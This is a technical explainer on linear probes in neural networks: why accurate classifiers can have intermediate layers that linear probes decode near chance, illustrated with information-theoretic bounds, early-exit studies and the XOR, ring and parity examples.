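# Why a small network can classify accurately while linear probes on its layers stay near chance

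## What linear probes measure and what they usually show

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of one layer of a trained neural network, whose weights stay fixed. The probe's accuracy shows how easily a linear classifier can tell the classes apart at that layer. In most image classifiers, probe accuracy rises from layer to layer and ends close to the accuracy of the whole network. But sometimes a small network classifies well even though probes on its intermediate layers do little better than guessing. There are several quite different explanations for how the network can still compute its answer from those layers.

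### The parts of a classifier and of a probe

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list, called its activations. In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant. A nonlinear function usually follows, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves other values unchanged. A convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, instead slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a channel, which is a map with one value per position. The number of channels is the layer's width. A layer with 64 channels on an 8×8 grid has 4,096 activations, 64 at each of 64 positions.

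The last layer is purely linear. This is the final head, which turns the last hidden activations into one score per class. Many convolutional networks apply global average pooling (GAP) just before it, replacing each channel's map by its mean over all positions. Whatever vector reaches the head after such steps is the head input. A function called softmax then converts the scores z₁ to z_K of the K classes into probabilities:

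p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The largest score always gets the largest probability, so softmax never changes which class wins.

A linear probe is the same device, attached somewhere else. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, defined it for the activations h of any layer as

softmax(Wh + b)

where W holds one row of weights per class and b one constant per class. Training adjusts only W and b, and a block on the gradients keeps the probe from altering the network. The boundary between classes i and j lies where their two scores are equal, that is, where (w_i − w_j)·h + b_i − b_j = 0. That is always a flat surface: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three. Classes are linearly separable if some linear classifier tells them apart without error. Researchers often use the phrase more loosely, for any layer where a linear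 probe scores well.

Training a linear probe is a convex problem, so low accuracy cannot come from getting stuck in a poor local minimum. For one example of class y, the loss is −z_y + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)). The scores z are linear in W and b, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a convex function of the scores, and the sum of these losses over all examples is also convex. Training can still stop too early, or the probe can fit the training examples and fail on new ones. Probes with a hidden layer of their own lose the guarantee against poor local minima. Belcher (2025) ran into this problem in *Towards an Understanding of Generalisation in Deep Learning*, where his two-layer probes never got beyond random accuracy at some layers.

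### Present is not the same as easy to use

Alain and Bengio wanted a way to look inside neural networks, which had a reputation as black boxes, and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. They were also motivated by a puzzle about why depth helps. By the data processing inequality, if Y depends on X, and Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. No layer can therefore add information about the input. By this measure the raw pixels are at least as good as any later layer, so there is no apparent benefit to depth.

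They answered that the inequality applies to the amount of information present, regardless of how hard that information is to use. They illustrated this with a photograph of a lion, shown as an ordinary picture and as a hex dump, which is the raw file printed as characters. The dump holds more information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape. A classifier network similarly transforms its input until the class is in a form that a linear head can use.

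A low probe score means that a linear classifier could not extract the class from a layer's activations, though the information may still be present. Alain and Bengio also pointed out that the training loss applies directly only to the last layer. Any linear separability in the middle layers is therefore a by-product of training.

### The 2016 baseline

Alain and Bengio first tried linear probes on a small network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes. The network had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, the last of which was the head. They put probes before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step. After training, the test error fell from each probe to the next, except for one slight kink. But MNIST is easy enough that a linear classifier on the raw pixels misclassifies only about 8% of the digits, so poor probe accuracy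 was unlikely at any layer.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and is much harder to classify. They probed ResNet-50 on it, a pretrained network of 16 blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input.

| Probe position | Channels | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| After block 1 | 256 | 0.94 |
| After block 3 | 256 | 0.88 |
| After block 7 | 512 | 0.76 |
| After block 8 | 1,024 | 0.77 |
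| After block 13 | 1,024 | 0.51 |
| After block 14 | 2,048 | 0.41 |
| After block 16 | 2,048 | 0.31 |

The trend reverses only once, at block 8, and by a single point. The probe after the first block has an error of 0.94, while guessing among 1,000 equally common classes gives 0.999. The probe is therefore right about 6% of the time, roughly sixty times as often as guessing.

Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over its positions before training these probes, so the probe after block 8 received 1,024 numbers. They did this because the full map, flattened into one vector with every channel at every position, has 14 × 14 × 1,024 = 200,704 entries. A probe on that vector for 1,000 classes would need about 200 million weights, which would take up a lot of storage and could overfit badly. With averaging, later probes received more numbers than earlier ones, because the number of channels grows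 with depth. That can't fully explain their lower error, because the error also falls from 0.77 to 0.51 across six blocks of identical width.

For Inception v3, another ImageNet network, they kept 1,000 randomly chosen activations per probe. That was a quarter of one layer with about 4,000 activations, but only about 1/400 of another with 426,320. They conceded that no simple choice would have been fair to all layers, but the error still fell smoothly with depth. In both cases, the probes were tested on a reduced version of each layer, so a low score may be due to either the layer or the reduction.

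### How separation grows with depth

Experiments on convolutional networks have found the same rise. Belcher repeated the experiment on four networks of the VGG family, a plain stack of convolutions, and the probes' test accuracy climbed gradually with depth in all four. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the last probes about matched the full network. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they reached 45–50%, compared with 55–60% for the full network. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports an almost linear rise over 300 classes in the much deeper ResNet-152, with the peak at the very end.

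Belcher also split the networks after every operation, and at this scale probe accuracy no longer rose steadily. With few exceptions, convolutions lowered it and ReLUs raised it. Part of this pattern follows from algebra. A linear layer turns x into Mx + c. A probe on its output computes W(Mx + c) + b, which equals (WM)x + (Wc + b), another linear probe on x. A linear layer alone can therefore never raise the best score a linear probe could reach on the training data, so gains in that score must come from the nonlinear functions. If the linear layer is injective, meaning different inputs always give different outputs, the best score stays the same.

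Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, proved the corresponding invariance for their own measure of separability. They then looked for the effect in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. They trained it on Tiny ImageNet and searched for flat boundaries that perfectly separate one class from the other 199. In the first feed-forward block of the trained network, they found such boundaries for 7 classes before the nonlinear function and for 177 after it. The search can miss boundaries, so 7 is a lower bound, but chance misses are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

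How much each layer contributes to separating the classes is less settled. In *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, He and Su (2022) measured separation fuzziness, roughly the spread within classes divided by the spread between class means. They define it as D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺), where SS_w and SS_b are the within-class and between-class scatter matrices and the plus sign marks a generalised inverse. On the training data, D shrank by about the same factor ρ at every layer, so that D_l ≈ ρ^l D₀ after l layers. In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, ρ was 0.818, which halves the fuzziness every 3.45 layers and leaves about 2% of it after 19. The pattern appears only after long training. In another 20-layer run, it began to show at epoch 100 and sharpened up to epoch 600.

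Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, call this law brittle and write that "just as many networks do not abide by it". They varied the strength of the nonlinearity and the amount of training noise, such as dropout or a high learning rate. Strong nonlinearity with little noise concentrated most of the separation in the last layers, while weak nonlinearity with a lot of noise concentrated it in the first. The same seven-hidden-layer network on MNIST gave very different curves under three settings. This makes weak probes on middle layers less surprising, because a network can do most of the separation in its last layers and still fit its training data. Test accuracy was highest when the separation was spread evenly across the layers.

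Fuzziness and probe accuracy are also different quantities, as purely linear networks show. Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026) derived an equal-factor law for these networks in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, under a strong symmetry assumption about the data. With L hidden layers of N units each, the ratio of within-class to between-class spread falls overall by a factor of about e^(−rL/N), where the rate r depends on the data and the architecture. The clusters therefore tighten, but by the algebra above, no layer can improve the best linear fit.

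The difference also explains why probe accuracy often flattens out long before the last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) recorded the layer at which probes first reach 95% of the network's final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, that was layer 7 of 19 in a VGG network and layer 20 of 34 in a ResNet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the ResNet needed 29 layers. The layers after this point, which they call the "tunnel", mostly compress classes that a linear probe can already tell apart.

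They claim this only for sufficiently large networks, and a small one may have no tunnel. Cutting the channels to a quarter moved the 95% point from layer 13 to layer 15 in an 18-layer ResNet, and from layer 7 to layer 8 in the VGG networks. These shifts are small, but they suggest that good probe scores appear in later layers when a network is narrow.

Probe accuracy commonly rises with depth after training, but no theorem guarantees it, and the rise is less dependable outside convolutional networks. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) found the usual pattern in ResNet-50, but in a vision transformer the early blocks first gained linear separability during training and then lost some of it. The same happened in versions with 12, 8 and 4 blocks. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) reports that probe accuracy gradually falls with depth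 in randomly wired logic gate networks, which compute with logical operations such as AND and OR. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists as an open problem why studies keep finding stronger linear representations of features in intermediate layers than in the final one.

### The puzzle

Probes can score poorly on layers that matter to the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a vision transformer trained to count objects. Swapping the middle-layer activations of the object patches flipped its prediction, although probes on those patches predicted the count only weakly. *One axis and two features* describes a smaller, cleaner case, in which a linear probe fails on one of eight features that the network still recovers with 95% accuracy.

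A probe's accuracy should be compared with chance, the best accuracy a classifier could reach without using its input. With K balanced classes, chance is 1/K, which is 50% for two classes, 10% for ten and 0.1% for a thousand. With unbalanced classes, it is the share of the most common class, so if 90% of the examples belong to one class, a probe with 91% accuracy is barely better than chance. Balanced accuracy and AUC have chance levels that don't depend on the class balance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, and its chance level is 1/K. For two classes, AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, and its chance level is 0.5.

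A probe is near chance when its score on held-out data is within sampling error of chance, or too little above it to account for the network's accuracy. With two balanced classes and 1,000 test examples, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so 52% is compatible with guessing. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is half a point, so 52% is a real but very weak signal. With many classes, the ratio to chance is more informative than the gap in points, as in the earlier example of 6% on ImageNet.

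Five explanations could account for a near-chance probe in a network that classifies well:

- The layer encodes the class nonlinearly, so that the information is there but no flat boundary can pick it out.
- The final head does the combining, and the class becomes readable only once it has added up many partial cues.
- Global average pooling removed the positions of the features before the probe received them, and the class depended on those positions.
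- The layer has too few channels to lay the classes out in a linearly separable way, or to give a pooled probe enough numbers to work with.
- The probe itself is at fault, through poor training, overfitting, badly scaled inputs or a misleading score.

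## What high accuracy guarantees about each layer

If a network classifies accurately, every layer on the only path from input to output must contain information about the class. The vector that enters the final linear head must contain it in a form that a linear classifier can read. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this for earlier layers, so a near-chance probe score there can correctly indicate that the class isn't linearly readable.

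### The tail decodes every layer

In a network without bypasses, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. If h_l(x) is the activations of layer l on input x, and the tail t_l is all the layers after it, then the network's output is t_l(h_l(x)). If the network classifies 95% of test images correctly, so does the tail, using only h_l as its input. The best possible decoder of any layer l is therefore at least 95% accurate on the test images.

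The data processing inequality gives the same result in bits. Let Y be the true class and Ŷ the predicted one. Each layer depends on Y only through the layer before it, so

I(Y; h₁) ≥ I(Y; h₂) ≥ … ≥ I(Y; h_L) ≥ I(Y; Ŷ)

Accuracy puts a floor under the last term. For K balanced classes and an error rate e, Fano's inequality gives

I(Y; Ŷ) ≥ log₂K − H(e) − e·log₂(K − 1)

where H(e) = −e·log₂e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e). With ten classes and 95% accuracy, the floor is 2.88 bits, out of the 3.32 bits needed to name the class. Every layer must carry at least that much.

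The inequality holds no matter how hard the information is to use. The tail argument is stronger because it shows that the remaining layers are enough to extract the class. A nonlinear probe with the architecture and weights of those layers would match the network exactly, though training such a probe from scratch might not find those weights.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and estimated the class information at each layer, I(Y; h), by training a small convolutional network to classify from h. The estimate stayed flat from the first layer to the last, while linear-probe accuracy rose with depth, most of all in the later layers. The amount of class information hardly changed, but it took a form that a linear probe could use more easily.

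Such estimates are rough. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, note that results depend heavily on the estimator, and cite a study in which the data processing inequality appeared to fail at one layer of a VGG network. The inequality is a theorem, so the estimate must be wrong. Their own experiment shows that the guarantee covers little besides the class. They used a linear decoder to reconstruct patches of each convolutional layer's input from its output in nine ImageNet networks. Among layers with filters wider than one pixel, the decoder recovered nearly all the variance at the first layer but only 10–40% at the last in seven of the networks.

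### The final head is itself a linear probe

The final head computes Vh_L + c from the head input h_L. A linear probe on the same vector computes Wh_L + b, where W and b can take any values. Setting W = V and b = c reproduces the network's predictions. The best linear probe on the head input is therefore at least as accurate as the network if we evaluate both on the same examples with the same metric.

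Training may not find the most accurate probe. It minimises cross-entropy on the training set, so a fully trained probe without regularisation has a training loss no higher than the network's. Its training accuracy can still be a little lower, because cross-entropy also depends on how confident each prediction is, but it can't be much lower if the network's loss is small. When the probe misclassifies an example, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that example is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the network's average training loss is 0.1, the probe can therefore be wrong on at most about 14% of the training examples. This bound doesn't apply to new examples, because the probe may overfit.

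A near-chance probe on the exact head input of an accurate network therefore points to a problem with the probing, such as poor training or activations taken from the wrong place. The output of the last convolution may not be the exact head input, because pooling, flattening or normalisation may come between them.

A linear layer never raises the best linear score, so a bound that holds for the output of a purely linear step such as GAP also holds for its input. If GAP averages over P positions, a probe on the flattened map can reproduce the pooling and the head together by giving every position of channel c the weight V_kc/P for class k. The algebra shows only that the best training score cannot rise from the last convolutional output to its average pool, or from the pool to the output scores. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* makes the stronger claim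 that all three must give the same probe accuracy in ResNet-152.

The guarantee that a linear probe can match the network's accuracy holds only after the last nonlinear function. Even one ReLU earlier, the remaining layers can combine activations in ways that no linear probe can copy, so a probe there can score near chance even when it is well trained and the network is accurate.

### Bypasses, partial readings and other labels

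The tail argument requires that the output depend on the input only through the probed vector. In a ResNet, a block turns x into x + r(x), and all later computation depends on this sum, so the guarantee holds for the sum but not for r(x) alone.

A bad probe score can accurately reflect that a layer contributes nothing. Alain and Bengio built a network for MNIST with 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each, which was too deep to train normally. Adding one long skip connection around the first half of the layers made it trainable, but their probes showed that the first half stayed unused. Its weights were not zero, but no useful signal passed through it. This could not be seen from the loss, which was falling. The published probe results cover only the first 2,000 training batches, so the idle layers might have come into use later.

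The guarantee also fails for a probe that receives only a pooled vector or a random subset of a layer's activations. Such a probe receives some function g(h_l), while the rest of the network takes the full h_l as input. The data processing inequality then gives only an upper bound on the probe's information about the label, I(Y; g(h_l)) ≤ I(Y; h_l). The same applies to a probe on one position of a transformer when later layers also use the other positions. This affects many published probe results, because Alain and Bengio considered some reduction necessary for any network much larger than their MNIST example. The guarantee holds for a pooled probe only where the network itself pools in the same way, as it often does just before the head.

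The guarantees apply only to the labels that the network predicts. Alain and Bengio point out that one can fit probes to any other label, but the network can discard whatever its task doesn't need. For example, a digit classifier may lose information about the thickness of the pen stroke.

Some labels merge the network's own classes, such as odd and even for a network that recognises digits. If that network is 99% accurate, every layer must allow some decoder to tell odd from even with at least 99% accuracy, but a linear probe may not reach that accuracy, even on the head input. For example, suppose the head input is a single number x, and the scores for three classes are −x, 1 and x. The second class has the highest score when x is between −1 and 1, so the head can pick out each of the three classes, but no single threshold on x separates the second class from the other two combined.

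### Why training can leave early layers unreadable

In ordinary training, the loss depends on layer l only through the tail. For cross-entropy, the gradient at that layer is

∂loss/∂h_l = J_lᵀ Vᵀ (p − y)

where p holds the predicted probabilities, y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and J_l holds the derivatives of the head input with respect to h_l. This gradient describes which changes to h_l would help the tail as it currently stands. It has no term that rewards a linear classifier on h_l.

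If we apply an invertible transformation to one layer's activations and have the next layer begin by undoing it, the network's outputs and loss stay the same, but a linear probe's score on the transformed layer may change completely. The loss therefore provides no basis for favouring either version. The architecture and training algorithm may still favour one, and the usual smooth rise in probe accuracy suggests that they often do. Alain and Bengio proposed discouraging linear separability at chosen layers during training to see whether the network would perform worse or adjust, but they left the question open.

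*Skim and Skip* (2026) reports that a multimodal retrieval model, which must rank the correct item first, scored 68.9 at its last layer and 0.01 at layer 12 when trained only on its final output. With extra losses at layer 12, the scores were 69.5 and 57.2. The near-zero score measures retrieval, not the accuracy of a trained linear probe, which might have extracted more information from that layer. But the last layer did just as well when layer 12 was readable, so layer 12's poor readability had no apparent benefit for the final score.

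### The price of early separability

Other experiments have found a drawback. Many of them use early-exit networks, which have extra classifiers, called exits, at intermediate layers so that the network can classify easy inputs without computing the remaining layers. Designers can train the network first, freeze it and then train the exits, which makes each exit much like a probe. They can also train everything jointly on a weighted sum of the losses, which pushes early layers to make the classes readable.

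Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, added a single exit to a ResNet on CIFAR-100, trying six positions and giving both losses equal weight. The exit reduced the final classifier's accuracy by up to 7%, with larger drops at earlier positions. They suspect that the early layers learned features useful to the exit and lost information that later layers needed. The drop was much smaller in a DenseNet, where every layer also feeds all later ones. This fits their explanation, since later layers can bypass features that the exit has distorted. *Channel selection using Gumbel Softmax* (2018) reports the same contrast between the two designs.

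Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, got a more favourable result. They trained four convolutional networks on Tiny ImageNet, each jointly with six exits. In every network, the best exit was more accurate than the original network, by as much as 4.5 points in VGG-16. When they froze the original networks and trained only the exits, the best exit beat the original in just one of the four. In the joint training, they gave the exits very small weights at first and then raised them, keeping the weights lowest for the earliest exits. That may be why they avoided the damage, but their networks and data also differed from those of Huang and colleagues.

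*How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) compares the methods directly, along with a mixed method that trains the network alone first and then trains it together with its exits. The table gives test accuracy in percent when the average computation per image is limited to a quarter or all of what the full network uses.

| Network and data | Training | Quarter of the cost | Full cost |
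|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | Frozen | 52.6 | 73.8 |
| | Joint | 62.8 | 74.2 |
| | Mixed | 62.2 | 75.9 |
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | Frozen | 56.7 | 70.4 |
| | Joint | 65.9 | 75.9 |
| | Mixed | 65.9 | 76.5 |
| Small vision transformer, ImageNet | Frozen | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| | Joint | 36.4 | 68.4 |
| | Mixed | 35.9 | 71.2 |

Joint training helped the early exits in all three networks. With the full compute budget, it lowered accuracy only in the vision transformer, by about 3 points, and the mixed method removed most of that loss. Early separability therefore conflicts with final accuracy in some networks, depending on the architecture and the order of training. The conflict persists in *ADC-RANet* (2026), where a method for reducing it raised the first exit's accuracy from 67.4% to 68.6% but lowered the last exit's from 74.3% to 74.1%.

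Locally supervised training is a harsher test. It splits a network into modules and trains each with its own classifier, and no gradient passes from one module to another. Wang and colleagues did this with their ResNet-32, using a pooled linear classifier at the end of each module:

| Number of modules | 1 (ordinary training) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 7.37% | 10.30% | 16.07% | 21.19% | 24.59% |

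Linear probes were far more accurate on the first modules of the locally trained network than at the same depth of the ordinary network. Their accuracy barely improved in later modules, and probes on the ordinary network overtook them. The estimated class information also dropped within the first few locally trained modules, whereas it stayed flat under ordinary training. By the data processing inequality, no later module could restore it. Wang and colleagues then changed the local objective so that each module also had to preserve information about its input. With 16 modules, this cut the error from 24.59% to 12.75%, which supports their view that lost information caused much of the drop in accuracy.

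The pattern extends to language models. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) split models of 125 million and 400 million parameters into two or four blocks. With four blocks, the first alone came close to the prediction loss of the whole stack. The gap between greedy local training and ordinary training more than doubled when the number of blocks rose from two to four. They caution that these results do not directly show that the first block discarded information.

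Local training can't isolate how much requiring separability hurts performance, because it also blocks feedback from later layers to earlier ones. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, identify another problem in Forward-Forward, a related method. When all layers learn at once, each layer's inputs keep shifting as the layers below it change. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) reports the result in its title for self-supervised learning, which uses no class labels. If the same holds for classifiers, requiring early separability would hurt narrow networks most.

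### Do linear interfaces force linear encoding?

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the architecture of transformers forces them to encode features linearly, which seems to guarantee more than the head bound does. A transformer language model keeps a vector h for each position in the text, and every layer adds to it. Some parts of the model read this vector by multiplying it by a matrix W, including the output layer, which scores possible next words, and the part of attention that copies content from one position to another. Saurez and colleagues call these parts linear interfaces, and claim that any feature decoded through one must lie in a fixed subspace, whatever the context.

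Suppose some weighting φ of the interface's outputs recovers the feature. The reading is then φᵀWh, which equals wᵀh with w = Wᵀφ. If two contexts give the same reading, their values of h can differ only in directions perpendicular to w, so the feature always appears along w.

But the proof assumes that a linear readout can recover the feature, so it can't establish that any particular feature is linearly readable. It only describes how linearly readable features are arranged. At the output layer, the network's accuracy justifies the assumption, and the result is the head bound again. At earlier layers nothing justifies it, because a matrix can pass on two numbers that reveal the class only in combination, and a later nonlinear step can combine them. Almost every neural network layer starts with a weighted sum of its inputs, so if passing through a linear interface forced linear encoding,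 linear probes would succeed at practically every layer of an accurate network.

Saurez and colleagues showed that the guarantee can fail when the output layer is nonlinear. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of its linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the vector entering that network reached only about 20%. Chance is about 1%, so the probe recovered some of the information the model used but missed most of it. With some random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, which turns modular arithmetic into rotation, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded.

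They also found linear directions for categories such as countries and animals in four language models. These results show that linear encoding is common in such models, but the accuracies come from the single best attention head for each method, so they are weak evidence about a typical layer. Saurez and colleagues exclude features that work through nonlinear gating, such as the attention step that determines which positions to read from.

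*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a way to look for the shortfall in earlier layers by comparing two readings of a layer's activations. One applies the model's output matrix directly, and the other first passes the activations through a small trained nonlinear network. The paper interprets a large difference as a sign of nonlinear encoding. However, the trained network might only have learned to rotate the activations into the directions that the output matrix uses, which a linear probe could do equally well. Telling these cases apart would require training a linear probe on the same layer.

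## How a layer can hold a class that linear probes miss

A linear probe can end up making the same prediction for every input even though the layer's activations determine the class exactly. This happens when the class depends on how several activations combine, while each activation has the same average in every class. This is the simplest way to get nonlinear entanglement, an arrangement of activations from which some decoder can recover the class but no linear classifier can recover it well. Two toy examples show this and are small enough to check by hand.

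### Four points and a ring

The XOR ("exclusive or") of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a layer has two activations, x₁ and x₂, and produces four points equally often. Class 1 consists of (0, 1) and (1, 0), and class 0 of (0, 0) and (1, 1), so each class occupies two opposite corners of a square. Each class has its mean at the centre of the square, (½, ½).

No line separates the two classes when class 1 contains the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) and class 0 contains (0, 0) and (1, 1). A separating line would need a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b that is positive at both class-1 points and negative at both class-0 points. But the two scores in each class add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so this sum would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

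*Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, a programming exercise for students of a deep learning textbook, fits a linear model to the four XOR points by least squares. The fitted weights are zero, and the model predicts 0.5 everywhere. Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third input makes the fit exact, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals the XOR at all four points.

In the second example, class 0 fills a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and class 1 fills a ring around it between radius 2 and radius 3. Both means lie at the origin. Any line that has the whole disc on one side also has part of the ring on that side, so no line separates the classes. The squared distance from the origin, x₁² + x₂², is at most 1 in the disc and at least 4 in the ring. A linear probe given this number as an extra input can separate the classes with a threshold of 2.5.

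### Equal class means leave the probe at chance

In both examples the linear probe fails because the class means coincide. We can see why with two balanced classes, labeled y = 0 and y = 1. A logistic probe, the two-class version of the softmax probe, assigns class 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b))). The gradient of its average loss with respect to w is the average of (p − y)h over all examples.

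At w = 0 and b = 0, every p is ½. Half of the examples then contribute +½h and the other half −½h, so the gradient is

(μ₀ − μ₁)/4

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the class means. The gradient with respect to b is zero because the classes are balanced.

A fully trained linear probe stays at chance loss, ln 2 ≈ 0.693, exactly when the class means coincide. If they coincide, the whole gradient is zero at zero weights. Because the loss is convex, that point is a global minimum, so no linear probe can get a lower loss. If the means differ, a small step against the gradient from zero weights brings the loss below ln 2.

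*LEACE* (2023) proves the same equivalence for any number of classes, in any proportions. One direction of the proof replaces each example's scores with the average scores of its class, which cannot raise the expected loss if the loss is convex. Since the scores are linear, these averages are the scores at the class means. If all the means coincide, every example then gets the same scores, so the probe does no better than a constant. Switching from logistic regression to a linear support vector machine therefore wouldn't help, because both minimise a convex loss.

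The paper uses this result to deliberately remove information from a network. Its method makes the class means equal while changing a layer's activations as little as possible, so a linear probe trained on the edited activations drops to chance. But the class may still be recoverable when the activations are combined with other information. In XOR, for example, the first bit determines the class once the second bit is known, so two linear probes, one for each value of x₂, would both score 100%.

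*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker version of this in real image embeddings. The study used LEACE to erase one attribute of face photographs from the embeddings of four vision models, across 85 pairs of attributes. In all four models, the erased attribute was still partly predictable among photographs that shared the same value of the other attribute in the pair.

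### Chance loss is not chance accuracy

A linear classifier can beat chance even when the two classes have equal means. On XOR, the rule "class 1 if x₁ + x₂ > ½" classifies three of the four points correctly, or 75%. In the ring example, a line that just touches the disc correctly classifies all of the disc and about 37% of the ring. With balanced classes, its accuracy is 68%, within a tenth of a percentage point of the best any line can achieve.

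Logistic regression doesn't find these classifiers because its loss also depends on the size of each score. When the class means coincide, any linear score has the same average in both classes. On XOR, x₁ + x₂ is always 1 in class 1, while in class 0 it is 0 or 2 equally often. A threshold can use this difference in spread to classify three of the four points correctly. But making the scores larger raises the logistic loss on the misclassified point by more than it lowers the total loss on the other three.

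The gap between logistic regression and the best linear classifier can be much larger than on XOR. Suppose a layer has a single activation that is always 0 in class 0, while in class 1 it is 1 in 99% of cases and −99 in the rest. Both class means are 0, so logistic regression stays at chance, but a threshold of ½ classifies 99.5% of examples correctly. This is a failure of the probe rather than nonlinear entanglement, since a very good linear classifier exists. It can't happen when the classes are perfectly linearly separable, because their means then lie on opposite sides of the boundary and must differ.

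AUC can also miss the better classifier. He and colleagues point out that a logistic probe fitted to optimality on data whose classes have equal means outputs a constant, so its AUC on that data is exactly 0.5. Other linear scores may still do better, as in the last example, where the raw activation has an AUC of 0.99. On XOR and the ring, though, every linear score has an AUC of exactly 0.5 because both classes are symmetric around the same centre, so AUC does not reveal the classifier with 75% accuracy.

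Accuracy is also unstable when the means almost coincide, as they would in a finite sample. If we start with 1,000 copies of each XOR point and remove one copy of (0, 0), the fitted weights become tiny but not zero, and the probe classifies three of the four points correctly. If we add a copy of (0, 0) instead, it classifies only one correctly. The loss is about 0.693 in both cases, so it is more reliable to report than accuracy.

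### Parity

XOR is the two-bit case of parity, which is 1 if an odd number of k bits are 1. Aspnes, Beigel and colleagues, in *The Expressive Power of Voting Polynomials*, recall Minsky and Papert's proof that a perceptron, which is a single linear classifier, cannot compute parity, and they work out how closely it can approximate it. If all inputs are equally likely, the best accuracy is

1/2 + C(k−1, ⌊(k−1)/2⌋)/2^k

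where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n, and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down.

To show that no linear classifier can do better, we write each bit as u_i = ±1, so that parity is the product of the bits up to a sign, and let f = ±1 be the classifier's answer. The classifier's accuracy is at most ½ + ½|E[f·u₁u₂…u_k]|, where E is the average over all inputs. We can assume that no weight is negative, since flipping an input bit only changes the sign of the product.

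Now pair up the inputs that differ only in bit i. Parity differs within each pair, so f gets exactly one of the two right whenever it gives both the same answer. Only pairs where f changes can contribute to the correlation |E[f·u₁u₂…u_k]|, which is therefore at most the fraction of such pairs. Because f can change only upwards as u_i rises, that fraction equals E[f·u_i]. Averaging over all k bits gives

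|E[f·u₁u₂…u_k]| ≤ E[f·(u₁ + … + u_k)]/k ≤ E|u₁ + … + u_k|/k = C(k−1, ⌊(k−1)/2⌋)/2^(k−1)

The second term of the formula is half of the last expression. A classifier reaches this limit if it counts the ones, sets a threshold just above ⌊(k−1)/2⌋, and assigns the correct class to each side of the threshold.

| Bits | Best linear classifier | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
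| 5 | 69% | 50% |
| 10 | 62% | 50% |
| 20 | 59% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 50% |

Logistic regression stays at 50% for every k ≥ 2 because each bit is 1 half the time in both classes. The difference between the two columns matters less with many bits, because even the best linear classifier is then barely more accurate than guessing.

Parity is also hard for many nonlinear probes. Any k − 1 of the bits are statistically independent of the parity, so every product of fewer than k bits has the same mean in both classes. A logistic probe on ten bits and all their products of up to nine bits would therefore stay at chance loss. It would need the product of all ten to lower its loss. As in the linear case, the probe may still be able to represent a better classifier. Razborov and Viola (2012) note in *Real Advantage* that raising the degree of a thresholded polynomial always improves its best possible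 agreement with parity.

### How one ReLU layer makes the class readable

A linear layer leaves equal means equal, but a ReLU can make them differ. Ma (2025), in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, goes through this remedy for XOR in a recap of a textbook chapter. Two hidden units are enough:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| Input | Class | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
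| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

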